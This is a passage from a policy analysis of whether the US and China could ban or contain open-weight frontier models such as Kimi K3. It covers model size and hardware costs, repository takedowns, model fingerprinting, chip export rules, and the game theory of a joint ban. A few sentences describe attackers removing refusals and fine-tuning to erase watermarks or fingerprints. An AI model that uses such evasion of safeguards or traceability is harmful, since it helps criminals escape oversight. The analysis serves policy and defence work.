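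The trend is not uniform. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a service in 2025, but Rong lists a published version of the newer Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial. DeepSeek may find such releases harder to sustain as outside investors look for a return. In October it reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*).

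Licence terms do almost nothing to limit cyber misuse, because only law-abiding companies will pay and criminals will ignore the terms. Keeping a flagship model closed has a much larger effect, because attackers cannot download it. Foreign businesses that want a model nobody can switch off cannot download it either. If Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot all kept their flagship models closed for commercial reasons, few new frontier open-weight models would be released, even without a ban from Beijing.

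## Enforcing a ban when weights have been copied

If Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot stopped publishing models, the ones they have already published would stay in circulation. How much that matters depends on how hard the files are to copy and run. Kimi K3 is harder to copy and run than most, because it is one of the largest models anyone has published.

### Copying Kimi K3 and running it

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's official description, *Kimi K3*, the weights are in MXFP4 format, which uses 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, so they should take up 1.4 terabytes (TB). The published files total 1.56 TB (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). MXFP4 also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which raises the expected size to about 1.49 TB. Layers that Moonshot kept at higher precision probably account for the rest.

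A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many households can buy, transfers 1.56 TB in about three and a half hours at full speed. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes about a day and a half. The files also fit on a 2 TB portable drive, which someone could carry across a border in a coat pocket.

Running the model takes far more equipment. To answer quickly, it needs all its weights in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Eleven of them hold 1,551 GB, slightly less than the size of the files, so the weights alone need twelve, and the text being processed needs additional memory. Manufacturers usually sell H200s in servers of eight, so a buyer would need two servers. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, which reduces the amount of calculation, but the next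 token may use different weights, so all of them have to stay available.

Users on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page estimated that new data-centre hardware to run Kimi K3 would cost between $550,000 and $1.5 million, and second-hand hardware at least $350,000. The cheapest suggestion was to link 16 of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop machines for about $100,000, but the user who proposed it had not yet got the model running that way. These figures are rough. For example, one participant had first claimed that eight chips with 640 GB of memory between them would be enough.

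Any of these sums would deter a teenager, but a state or a successful ransomware gang could easily pay them. The largest models are easy to copy, but serving thousands of customers at once is hard because it takes many times the hardware needed to run a single copy.

Renting lowers the barrier for small users. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, sixteen H200s would cost $48 an hour. Willison found seven companies selling access to Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output.

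Smaller versions lower it further. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a third-party copy compressed to about 2.5 bits per weight, and GrEarl's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* includes a 2-bit copy packaged to run on people's own machines. Moonshot trained the model to work at 4 bits, so further compression probably reduces quality somewhat, and an attacker would have to test how much hacking skill remains.

A developer can also distil a large model into a small one. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it published versions of R1 with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists the file sizes of these and other small models, including Qwen3.8-27B from August 2026 and OpenAI's older gpt-oss-120b. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), a single DGX Spark ran gpt-oss-120b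 with enough memory left over for 59 simultaneous requests of up to 8,704 tokens each.

| Model | Size of the files | Download at 1 gigabit per second | Hardware that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | Twelve H200s |
| Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits per weight | About 0.9 TB | 2 hours | Seven H200s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | 9 minutes | One DGX Spark |
| Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits per weight | 31 GB | 4 minutes | One high-end graphics card |

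The government tests of hacking ability focused on large models, so they do not show how well a 27-billion-parameter model can write exploits. Small models tend to retain routine skills better than the most difficult skills, and routine skills made up much of the South Korean campaign.

### Where the law could act

A government has the most control before anyone uploads the weights. Few companies can train a frontier model, and officials know who they are. A release ban would stop the companies within the country's jurisdiction but nobody outside it. Özcan and colleagues point out that when one developer considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can release a similar one after minimal evaluation. The ban also wouldn't stop a thief or a disgruntled employee from publishing a closed model's weights, and developers' security would matter more once they stopped publishing willingly.

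After release, the obvious target for enforcement is the repository that hosts the weights. Hugging Face could delete Kimi K3 on the day it received an order. But Moonshot's description of the model also links to ModelScope, Alibaba's repository in China, which an American order would not reach. Hugging Face could automatically block re-uploads of exact copies, but it would have more trouble blocking conversions like GrEarl's, because changing the format changes every file. People could also share the files directly with each other, as film pirates do, without using a repository. A takedown would stop casual users and inconvenience companies, but determined users would need only an hour or two to find a copy.

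Tech Policy Press quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says weights spread around the world "in minutes" and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. For Kimi K3, "hours" would be more accurate, though the difference would hardly matter to a regulator. The article responds that mandatory safety reviews cannot be enforced without a ban, so someone must find a way to restrict the models that fail. That is a good reason to review a model before publication, but it does not make a later recall any more practical.

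Cloud companies are easier to regulate when they sell access to a model than when they rent out machines. The seven sellers of Kimi K3 on OpenRouter had to advertise it, and they keep accounts and payment records. A government could order those in its jurisdiction to stop selling access. This would cut off businesses that want convenience. It would also cut off some criminals, since the attacker in South Korea probably bought access through a reseller. A company that rents out bare machines usually does not know which model a customer has loaded, and it would have to inspect the customer's private work to find out. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those training large models with potential for cyberattacks. It never finalised the rule, which covered training but not running a downloaded model. Attackers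 could also use foreign providers, front companies or stolen accounts.

Commercial users are the easiest group to control. A bank, for example, has auditors, can lose its licence and employs lawyers who read government notices. Govrin writes in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* that the security advisories officials considered in July were meant to scare regulated companies away from Chinese models. An advisory needs no new law, and many banks would treat it almost as a prohibition. It would have no effect on criminals or on companies that do not know which models are in the products they buy. Cursor's customers, for example, did not know they were using a tool built on a Moonshot model.

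### Tracing a renamed model

An uploader can rename a model in seconds and label its repository however they like. Further training, merging with other models and pruning (deleting the less useful weights) also change the numbers in the files. To trace a model's origin, an investigator has to find a feature that survives these changes.

An investigator who has the files can compare them with those of the suspected original. Older comparison methods break easily. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several on altered models, where a score close to 1 should indicate that two models are related. One method's score fell almost to zero after pruning, and another's never exceeded 0.58. The paper's new method stayed near 1 for every fine-tuned model and held up after pruning. *SELF* (2025) reports a deliberate attempt to destroy the evidence by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter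 version of Meta's Llama 2. The origin remained recognisable even after the extra training had badly damaged the model, so someone trying to disguise a stolen or banned model this way would ruin it before hiding its origin.

Most tests of methods for tracing a model to its base involve developers who weren't hiding the connection. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) links derivatives to their base models using the internal pattern behind a model's refusals, and tests this on 76 derivatives. The match was closest for models that had only been compressed and weakest for merged models. But the researchers chose derivatives by their number of "likes" on Hugging Face, where popular models normally name their base. An attacker would also want to remove the refusals that the method depends on.

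A company that offers a model as an online service may not hand over the files, so a regulator may have only the model's outputs to examine. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, put 250 fixed questions to 32 open-weight models and compared each model's most probable words. Using only the top five output tokens, their method ranked a related pair above an unrelated one about 87% of the time. Models fine-tuned from the same base had an average similarity of 0.39, against 0.22 for models with no known connection, but models that developers had trained separately on identical data scored 0.48. A regulator who set the threshold low enough to catch real derivatives would therefore also accuse developers who had only used the same data. After correction for shared vocabulary, the separately trained models still scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned ones, at 0.35 against 0.33.

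Filters that a provider adds around a model can also mislead an investigator. Govrin mentions a GLM model whose behaviour differed by 15 points between two providers, although the weights were identical.

Developers can make tracing easier by planting a mark in the model before release. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a mark that the researchers detected in all 57 of their tests, with no false alarms on three unmarked models. The mark also passed to a model distilled from the marked one. In *DNF* (2026), however, two rounds of light fine-tuning completely erased one kind of mark and left another intact. Moonshot has little reason to plant a mark that would help Washington enforce a ban on its models, but American developers could use a mark that survives distillation to show who had copied them.

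The largest models in these tests had about 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's size. The methods already look good enough to confirm a suspicion about a company that must open its files to an auditor. They are much less reliable for judging an online service from outside, and they cannot help with a private copy that investigators haven't found.

### The November 2026 rule on chips

Weights are useless without chips, which are physical, expensive and made by a handful of companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new export rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. American rules already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. BIS said in its announcement that the new rule was meant to close that gap.

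The rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The test is where the customer has its headquarters, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the data centres themselves as being in the embargoed countries. Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting conditions.

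*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, nearly 50 times the sixteen that would run one copy of Kimi K3.

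The threshold restrains the training of new models but barely affects the use of existing ones. A cluster of 760 H200s running at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run that both the Biden framework and the Chinese draft singled out. A run a fifth as large would still take two years. A Chinese developer could rent 700 chips at each of several sites, but sites are counted together if they are networked to work as one, and training a single model across unconnected sites would be very difficult. These limits fit the stated aim of stopping companies in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips.

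Everyone outside those countries can still run Chinese weights on American chips. A Danish hospital or a Romanian criminal with its own copy of Qwen is unaffected. Chinese companies using Chinese-made chips are also unaffected, and they may get some American chips legally at home. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed case-by-case licences for China, provided that total shipments of a product stayed below half of those to American customers and that buyers screened remote users.

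The November rule tightened chip controls but may encourage open release, because Chinese developers that lose rented computing capacity abroad have more reason to release models that foreign customers can run on their own hardware. The rule also deleted export classification 4E091, the only US export control written for AI model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

The rule took effect on 19 November, and it is too early to say how well it works. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days from that date to get a licence, and public comment runs until 19 January 2027. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

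### Controls on distillation and training data

Chinese developers also learn from American models. Govrin reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of using 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to train its Kimi models. If American companies could prevent this, future Chinese models might fall further behind, whether or not Beijing allowed their release.

Banning distillation would not work, as Fedasiuk (2026) explains in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. Every AI laboratory uses the technique, often on its own models, and any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Fedasiuk wants Washington to punish the fraud that accompanies distillation on an industrial scale by sanctioning the companies responsible. Fraud is a more practical target because fake accounts and false identities leave evidence. Sanctions would hurt a company that needs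 American customers or investors more than a developer that has neither.

It is uncertain how much this would slow Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Fedasiuk accepts that distillation helps Chinese laboratories get started on reasoning, but credits DeepSeek's R1 mainly to an advance in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Fedasiuk thinks stopping the copying would slow Chinese progress without ending it. The effect on hacking ability may be even smaller, because Anthropic's filters already keep much exploit writing out of the answers that others can copy.

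Training data is another possible target. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that American firms sell custom training data to Chinese laboratories, and argues that the government could stop these sales under existing law. Such a rule would be easy to apply to American vendors, because contracts and invoices document their sales. But Chinese laboratories could then look for vendors in other countries or pay for the work to be done in China.

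### Encryption, LLaMA, gun files and Huawei

Governments and companies have tried before to withdraw technology after its release. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), and others soon put it online. It spread abroad quickly, although American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export controls did not cover printed books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters exported a new version on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the program.

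The same controls worked quite well on companies. For years, Netscape gave most foreign customers a browser with deliberately weak encryption. A French researcher broke that encryption in about a week in 1995. Law-abiding users abroad got worse protection, although anyone determined enough could get PGP.

The encryption program PGP is a good comparison for the Kimi K3 files already in circulation, but not for Kimi K3's successor. PGP ran on a home computer, and a few volunteers could write the next version. Building a new frontier model takes a large company with thousands of chips, and a government can find such a company. Encryption is also used mainly for protection, so its spread did less harm than the spread of a hacking tool might.

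The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA is a closer comparison. Meta announced the model in February and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but the files kept circulating. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had fine-tuned it for under $600, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

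Most businesses did not use the leaked LLaMA files because the licence ruled out commercial use, and several groups spent money training substitutes that companies could use legally. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for commercial use as well. The leak shows that a restriction can hold for companies after it has failed for hobbyists. But no law made it a crime to hold LLaMA, and Meta had little reason to pursue individuals, so the leak is weak evidence about a ban with criminal penalties. The largest LLaMA model also took up about a twelfth as much disk space as Kimi K3, even though it used four times as many bits per weight.

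The US government tried to stop the spread of files for 3D-printed guns. In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed posted the design of a plastic pistol called the Liberator. Within days the State Department ordered the group to take the files down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. Copies stayed available on file-sharing sites throughout the years of litigation that followed, some of it over free speech.

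Police could still look for printed guns, and a Japanese court sent a man to prison in 2014 for making them. Someone running a banned model needs only a computer that looks like any other, so possession of weights would be harder to police than possession of a printed gun. Future supply would be easier to restrict for frontier models than for guns, because hobbyists kept improving gun designs without any help from industry and could not do the same for the models.

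Removing Huawei's equipment from telephone networks is the most successful of the four cases, but also the least like stopping hackers. In July 2020 Britain told its operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. In the United States, Congress first gave small carriers $1.9 billion of the $5 billion they needed, and did not add the rest until December 2024. The work was slow and expensive, but regulators knew which companies had the equipment because every operator needed a licence. The equipment also stood on masts and needed parts and updates from its maker.

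A downloaded model needs none of those things from its developer, and an employee can install a renamed one without telling anyone. In another respect, models are easier to remove, because a company that uses Kimi K3 through a standard API can sometimes switch to another model by changing a few lines of code, though one that has fine-tuned it would have to repeat that work. The larger difference is that governments removed Huawei equipment to protect the networks that contained it, while a ban on open-weight models would aim to disarm attackers elsewhere.

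### Firms, criminals and states

A ban meant to keep Chinese models out of banks, hospitals and government contractors could largely succeed. Those organisations can be fined, and current tracing methods are good enough for an audit. Some would break the rule by accident because products they had bought contained the models. The ban would also hurt defenders, since a company under attack could no longer do what Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

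The same ban would do little against criminals who already have a copy. It could raise costs for those who buy online access to the model, because reputable hosts would drop it and the remaining sellers might charge more or cheat their customers. This would deter some beginners.

The better argument for a release ban against determined attackers is that old models lose value. If no developer anywhere published anything stronger than GLM-5.3, criminals would keep using GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. But defenders with newer closed models could find and fix the flaws it can exploit, and after a year or two it would work mainly against organisations that had not installed the fixes. The inspections in South Korea showed that there are many such organisations. Attackers would also build better tools around the old model and train it further, so it would age more slowly than its test scores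 suggest.

A ban would affect some hostile states more than others. China could still supply its own hackers with models, but North Korea has no known frontier developer. If new releases stopped, its Kimsuky group would have to keep using old weights, steal new ones or go back to closed services, where a provider can see what it is doing.

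## Whether a joint American and Chinese ban would hold

The open-weight models attackers already have will lose value only if nobody publishes better ones, and neither the United States nor China can prevent that alone. An American release ban would not bind Chinese developers. If only China had a ban, Nvidia, Google and Meta could win over Chinese developers' foreign users, and the security gain would last only until American open-weight models caught up with the Chinese ones. A joint ban could avoid both problems if each government expected the other to keep to it.

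### The choice as a game

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that expectation is reasonable. Suppose that every six months each government decides whether its developers may publish frontier weights, and assign illustrative point values to the results. If both governments forbid publication, criminals have fewer capable models to use, and each country gains security worth 2 points. If either country publishes, attackers everywhere can download the model, so neither country gets those points. Foreign users are worth 3 points to a country that publishes alone, and 1 point to each country if both publish.

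| | China stops | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 2 points each | United States 0, China 3 |
| United States publishes | United States 3, China 0 | 1 point each |

If the governments made this choice only once, both would publish. Publishing earns the United States 3 points instead of 2 if China stops, and 1 instead of 0 if China publishes, and the same is true for China in reverse. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government ends up with 1 point although each would have had 2 if both had stopped.

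Larger cyber losses can remove the dilemma. If the security were worth 4 points, a government that expected the other to stop would do best to stop too, because publishing alone would earn it only 3. It would still publish if it expected the other to publish, so each would need reassurance that the other planned to stop. Only losses that a ban would prevent in both countries count, such as those from criminals' attacks on banks. This excludes spying between the two governments, because state hackers could keep using their own country's closed models.

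A ban can also hold if the two governments deal with each other repeatedly, even when security is worth only 2 points. Suppose each threatens to resume publishing for good if the other cheats. A government that cheats gains 1 point immediately (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 point in every later round (1 instead of 2). Let w be the weight a government gives to each round relative to the one before. The later losses add up to w + w² + w³ + … = w/(1 − w), which exceeds the immediate gain of 1 if w is above one half. If the other side takes four rounds, or two years, to discover the cheating, w has to be above 0.84.

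A leader will give later rounds less weight if he expects to leave office soon or thinks the agreement will collapse anyway. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, about four rounds away.

The two countries' real payoffs are also unequal. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight, so China has many users to lose. The United States could gain customers from a joint ban, because its best models are closed. Suppose foreign users are worth 5 points to China if it publishes alone and 3 if both countries publish. China would then get 3 points with no ban and 2 under a joint one. An American threat to resume publishing could not hold China to the ban, because China would prefer that both countries publish.

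To get China to agree, Washington would have to offer something or wait until cyber losses made security matter more to Beijing. Tech Policy Press suggests gaining leverage by requiring all models, foreign and domestic, to meet American safety rules before they can enter the American market. Hedlin proposes building frontier American open-weight models so that the two governments' commitments would be comparable. Without them, Hedlin warns, an American proposal could look like a pretext for crippling China's AI industry. Hedlin is arguing for common safety standards rather than a ban, but the same concern applies to a ban. The drawback is that the United States would have to release more capable models now in order to bargain over them later.

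The game is useful for identifying the conditions that affect whether a ban would hold, but it can't be used to predict what Trump or Xi will do. Each government is also a single player in the game, although Alibaba and China's security officials would probably rate the same outcome very differently.

### Detecting a violation

A government could hardly conceal a public release, because foreign users must be able to find the model to adopt it. American officials would see a new Zhipu model on Hugging Face or ModelScope within hours, so a violation of this kind would be easier to detect than most of those that arms inspectors look for.

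Even if the two governments detected a release quickly, people around the world could have copies before they had discussed it. Neither government could then recall the model, whereas a country that falls behind on a promise to buy soybeans can buy them later. Retaliating once and then forgiving often sustains cooperation in repeated games. Here it could restore the ban, but not the lost security until the model became outdated. A single defiant company or thief could therefore do lasting damage to an agreement that both governments wanted to keep.

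Someone could also post weights anonymously on a file-sharing site, and investigators might be unable to trace them to a closed model. A government could stage such a leak and deny it, or be accused of staging one when the weights had been stolen.

Secret transfers would be harder to detect than publication. For example, Beijing could let a Chinese company install a frontier model for a favoured government in the Gulf. Washington might never find out, because the two servers needed to run a copy of Kimi K3 would not stand out in any data centre. The United States could make similar arrangements with its allies. Such deals would win fewer users than publication and do less harm, unless the recipient leaked the files.

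Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) that open-weight models suit cooperation between rivals, because researchers anywhere can inspect the weights and check whether a model meets an agreed standard. This is a good argument for common standards on published models but a weaker one for a ban, because outsiders couldn't inspect unpublished weights.

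A ban limited to models with strong hacking abilities would require testing each model before its weights are published, while only the developer has them. Each government would have to trust the other's testers or send its own into the other country's laboratories. Even honest testers can misjudge a model, as Japan's institute nearly did with GLM-5.3.

### Developers outside the ban

Few developers outside the United States and China could replace American and Chinese ones. Hedlin cites a count in which American developers produced 59 significant models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and French and British developers one each. The count does not measure how far other countries' models trail, and the British, American and Japanese government tests of hacking ability compared only American and Chinese models.

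Size gives a rough indication of how far other countries' models trail Kimi K3. Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral published in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3. A.X K1, from South Korea's SK Telecom, has 519 billion, and the Indian company Sarvam published a model with 105 billion in early 2026. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute published a Falcon model with 180 billion in 2023. These figures cannot be used to calculate the lag in months, because all four models are months or years older than Kimi K3 and size is an imperfect guide to ability.

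The delay from a joint ban can still be estimated by assuming how far open-weight models would lag behind closed ones. Without leaks, the delay equals the lag of the best developer outside the ban minus today's lag. Suppose a closed model reaches a new level of exploit writing in January 2027. With today's lag of about six months (the British institute's range is four to seven), an open-weight model would match it in July 2027. If China and the United States stopped the release of open weights and the best outside developer trailed by 18 months, an open-weight model would match it in July 2028, a delay of 12 months.

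A leak of equally capable weights would end the delay early. In the table, the risk of a public leak is constant throughout the delay, and each month is weighted by the probability that no leak has happened yet. Both this risk and the outside developers' lag are assumptions.

| Chance of a public leak per year | Outside developer 12 months behind | 18 months behind | 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
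| None | 6 months' delay | 12 months | 18 months |
| 20% | 6 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| 80% | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months |

If leaks are rare, the delay depends mostly on how far outside developers trail. If leaks are common, even a two-year lag adds little delay, and better security at the laboratories would help more than bringing Mistral into the agreement. A leak would help criminals if someone published or sold the weights, but a foreign intelligence service that stole them would probably keep them to itself. Each figure in the top row would be two months higher if the current lag were four months, and one month lower if it were seven.

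The ban would itself change how far outside developers trail. Their lag would stay short at first because they could build on Chinese models already in circulation. A Korean laboratory, for example, could train GLM-5.3 further and publish a stronger version. The lag would probably grow as those models aged and no new Chinese releases replaced them. But every customer who wanted to run a new model independently would turn to the developers still publishing, which would bring them money and a reason to work faster. Chinese engineers might join these developers, though Beijing's treatment of Manus suggests it would try to stop companies from moving abroad.

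France would then face the same temptation as the two larger powers. The United States could press Mistral to stop releasing open-weight models by threatening to cut off its supply of Nvidia chips, but that would be a drastic step against an ally. If Mistral stopped, the delay would depend on how far behind the next-best developer was.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, but neither government has announced an agreement to limit open-weight releases. They came closest to the subject at their May meeting in Beijing. According to The Wire China, American media reported that the agenda included misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, though neither government confirmed this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according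 to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Taken literally, his description would rule out publishing those models. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Two months later, on 23 July, the United States and China joined the other 19 economies of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in signing a statement in Chengdu that backed open-source models with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The same week, White House officials accused Moonshot of copying an American model.

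Before the September summit in Washington, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Excluding them made agreement easier but also removed the concession Beijing might have valued most in exchange for limits on its open-weight models.

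At the summit, which began on 24 September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and hold a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The passages on AI do not mention open weights. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

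On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A conditional rule on publication would need such tests, so this is the most useful item for any later agreement on open weights. A week later, the two governments had still not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

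When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump also spoke against global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That plan does not involve negotiating an end to Chinese releases.

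### Common interests and distrust

Both governments have reason to fear criminals with capable models. According to The Wire China, a serious incident could also turn the public in both countries against open models, which each government wants for its own economic reasons. Officials on both sides have begun to look for risks. China's internet regulator has urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated institute has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper would start with a technical working group, then develop shared standards and perhaps later set limits on model capabilities.

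Tech Policy Press goes further and proposes that the two countries restrict models that fail a safety review. It notes that they already cooperate against child abuse networks and scam centres, and expects cooperation on AI to last if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical". The comparison is imperfect because China gains foreign customers by publishing models, while neither country gains any by tolerating scam centres.

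Competition makes each government suspicious of the other's motives. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American controls, and in November the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules.

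Cyberattacks are an especially awkward subject because both countries carry them out. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* recounts that Trump, when asked after the May meeting, said he had raised cybersecurity and that Xi had talked about American attacks in China.

Past agreements suggest how each side might behave. China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026, but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China has learned to fulfil its promises "step by step" to keep some leverage. Farm purchases can be made in stages, but publishing even one frontier model would defeat much of the purpose of a ban. Beijing also has reason to doubt Washington,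 since the Trump administration scrapped its predecessor's framework for controlling model weights, and a later president could do the same to a joint ban.

A full joint ban looks unlikely to hold on present terms, mainly because China would give up more than the United States and get little in return. A shared waiting period before releasing the models best at writing exploits would be easier to sustain. Chinese developers would still get their foreign users some months later, so they would have less to gain by cheating. Zhipu has already accepted a short delay for GLM-5.3 without a treaty.

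## How far allies rely on open-weight models now

If Chinese developers had to hold back their strongest models, hospitals and ministries in allied countries would go without them too. How much they would lose depends on how much they use open-weight models now. No public source measures that directly, but Hugging Face counts downloads, OpenRouter counts traffic and a Washington think tank counts national projects. Chinese models lead in downloads and traffic worldwide, but most public projects in allied countries build on American or French models, or train their own.

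### Downloads and derivatives

Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads, about twice the 476 million for Meta's Llama. Mistral led in late 2023, but by January 2026 it had 124 million downloads and DeepSeek had just passed it.

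A broader study, *Economies of Open Intelligence* by Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues (2025), covers 851,000 models of all kinds. Britain and Germany each had a larger share of popular new models in 2025 than France, according to the study's figures as reported in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. This is probably because the study includes image generators made by British and German companies.

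| What the source counts | Chinese models | American models | European models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of language models to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | 163 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of downloads of popular new models, 2025 | 44% | 28% | Britain, Germany and France: 6% | The Decoder |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | About 26% | 4% | Lambert and Brand |

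American companies' models are still widely downloaded. Google's had 418 million downloads in 2026 by mid-August and Meta's had 227 million, according to Fortune (2026). Among their newer models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads by the end of November and Meta's Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million, according to ifeng's *Chinese Models Lead Global Open-Source AI* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

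These figures are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. If a software company downloads a fresh copy of a small Qwen model every hour to test its product, it adds 720 downloads in a month, even if nobody reads the answers. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3 once and copies it to fifty servers adds only one. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but argue that the broad trends hold, because other measures of use show the same pattern.

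Very small models also make up most of the totals. According to Wallstreetcn's *American Open Models Have Been Copying China's Homework*, which covers Hugging Face's summer report, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. A ban on frontier releases would therefore not affect most of the models people download. The large models may still matter a great deal, because one copy can serve a whole ministry.

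The national figures show where a model's maker is based but not where its users are, which is their biggest gap for judging allied dependence. A Qwen download counts as Chinese whether it happens in Munich or Jakarta. Hugging Face's *State of Open Source* report for spring 2026 found that people tend to use models from their own region, so Chinese models may have a smaller share in Europe than worldwide. About half of all downloads are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country. Many of these models are repackaged versions of Qwen or Llama, so the national totals miss some use of both.

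Derivatives are better evidence of use, because making one takes some work. Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by late November. In the summer it had 151,448 and Google's models had 82,506, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. The report also said Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen in August, but it may have used a looser definition, since Hugging Face's count for March rises from 113,000 to over 200,000 if it includes every model tagged Qwen.

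Most derivatives have few users. About 86% of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads. Some of the most useful derivatives never appear there. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records has good reason not to publish the result.

### Traffic and company use

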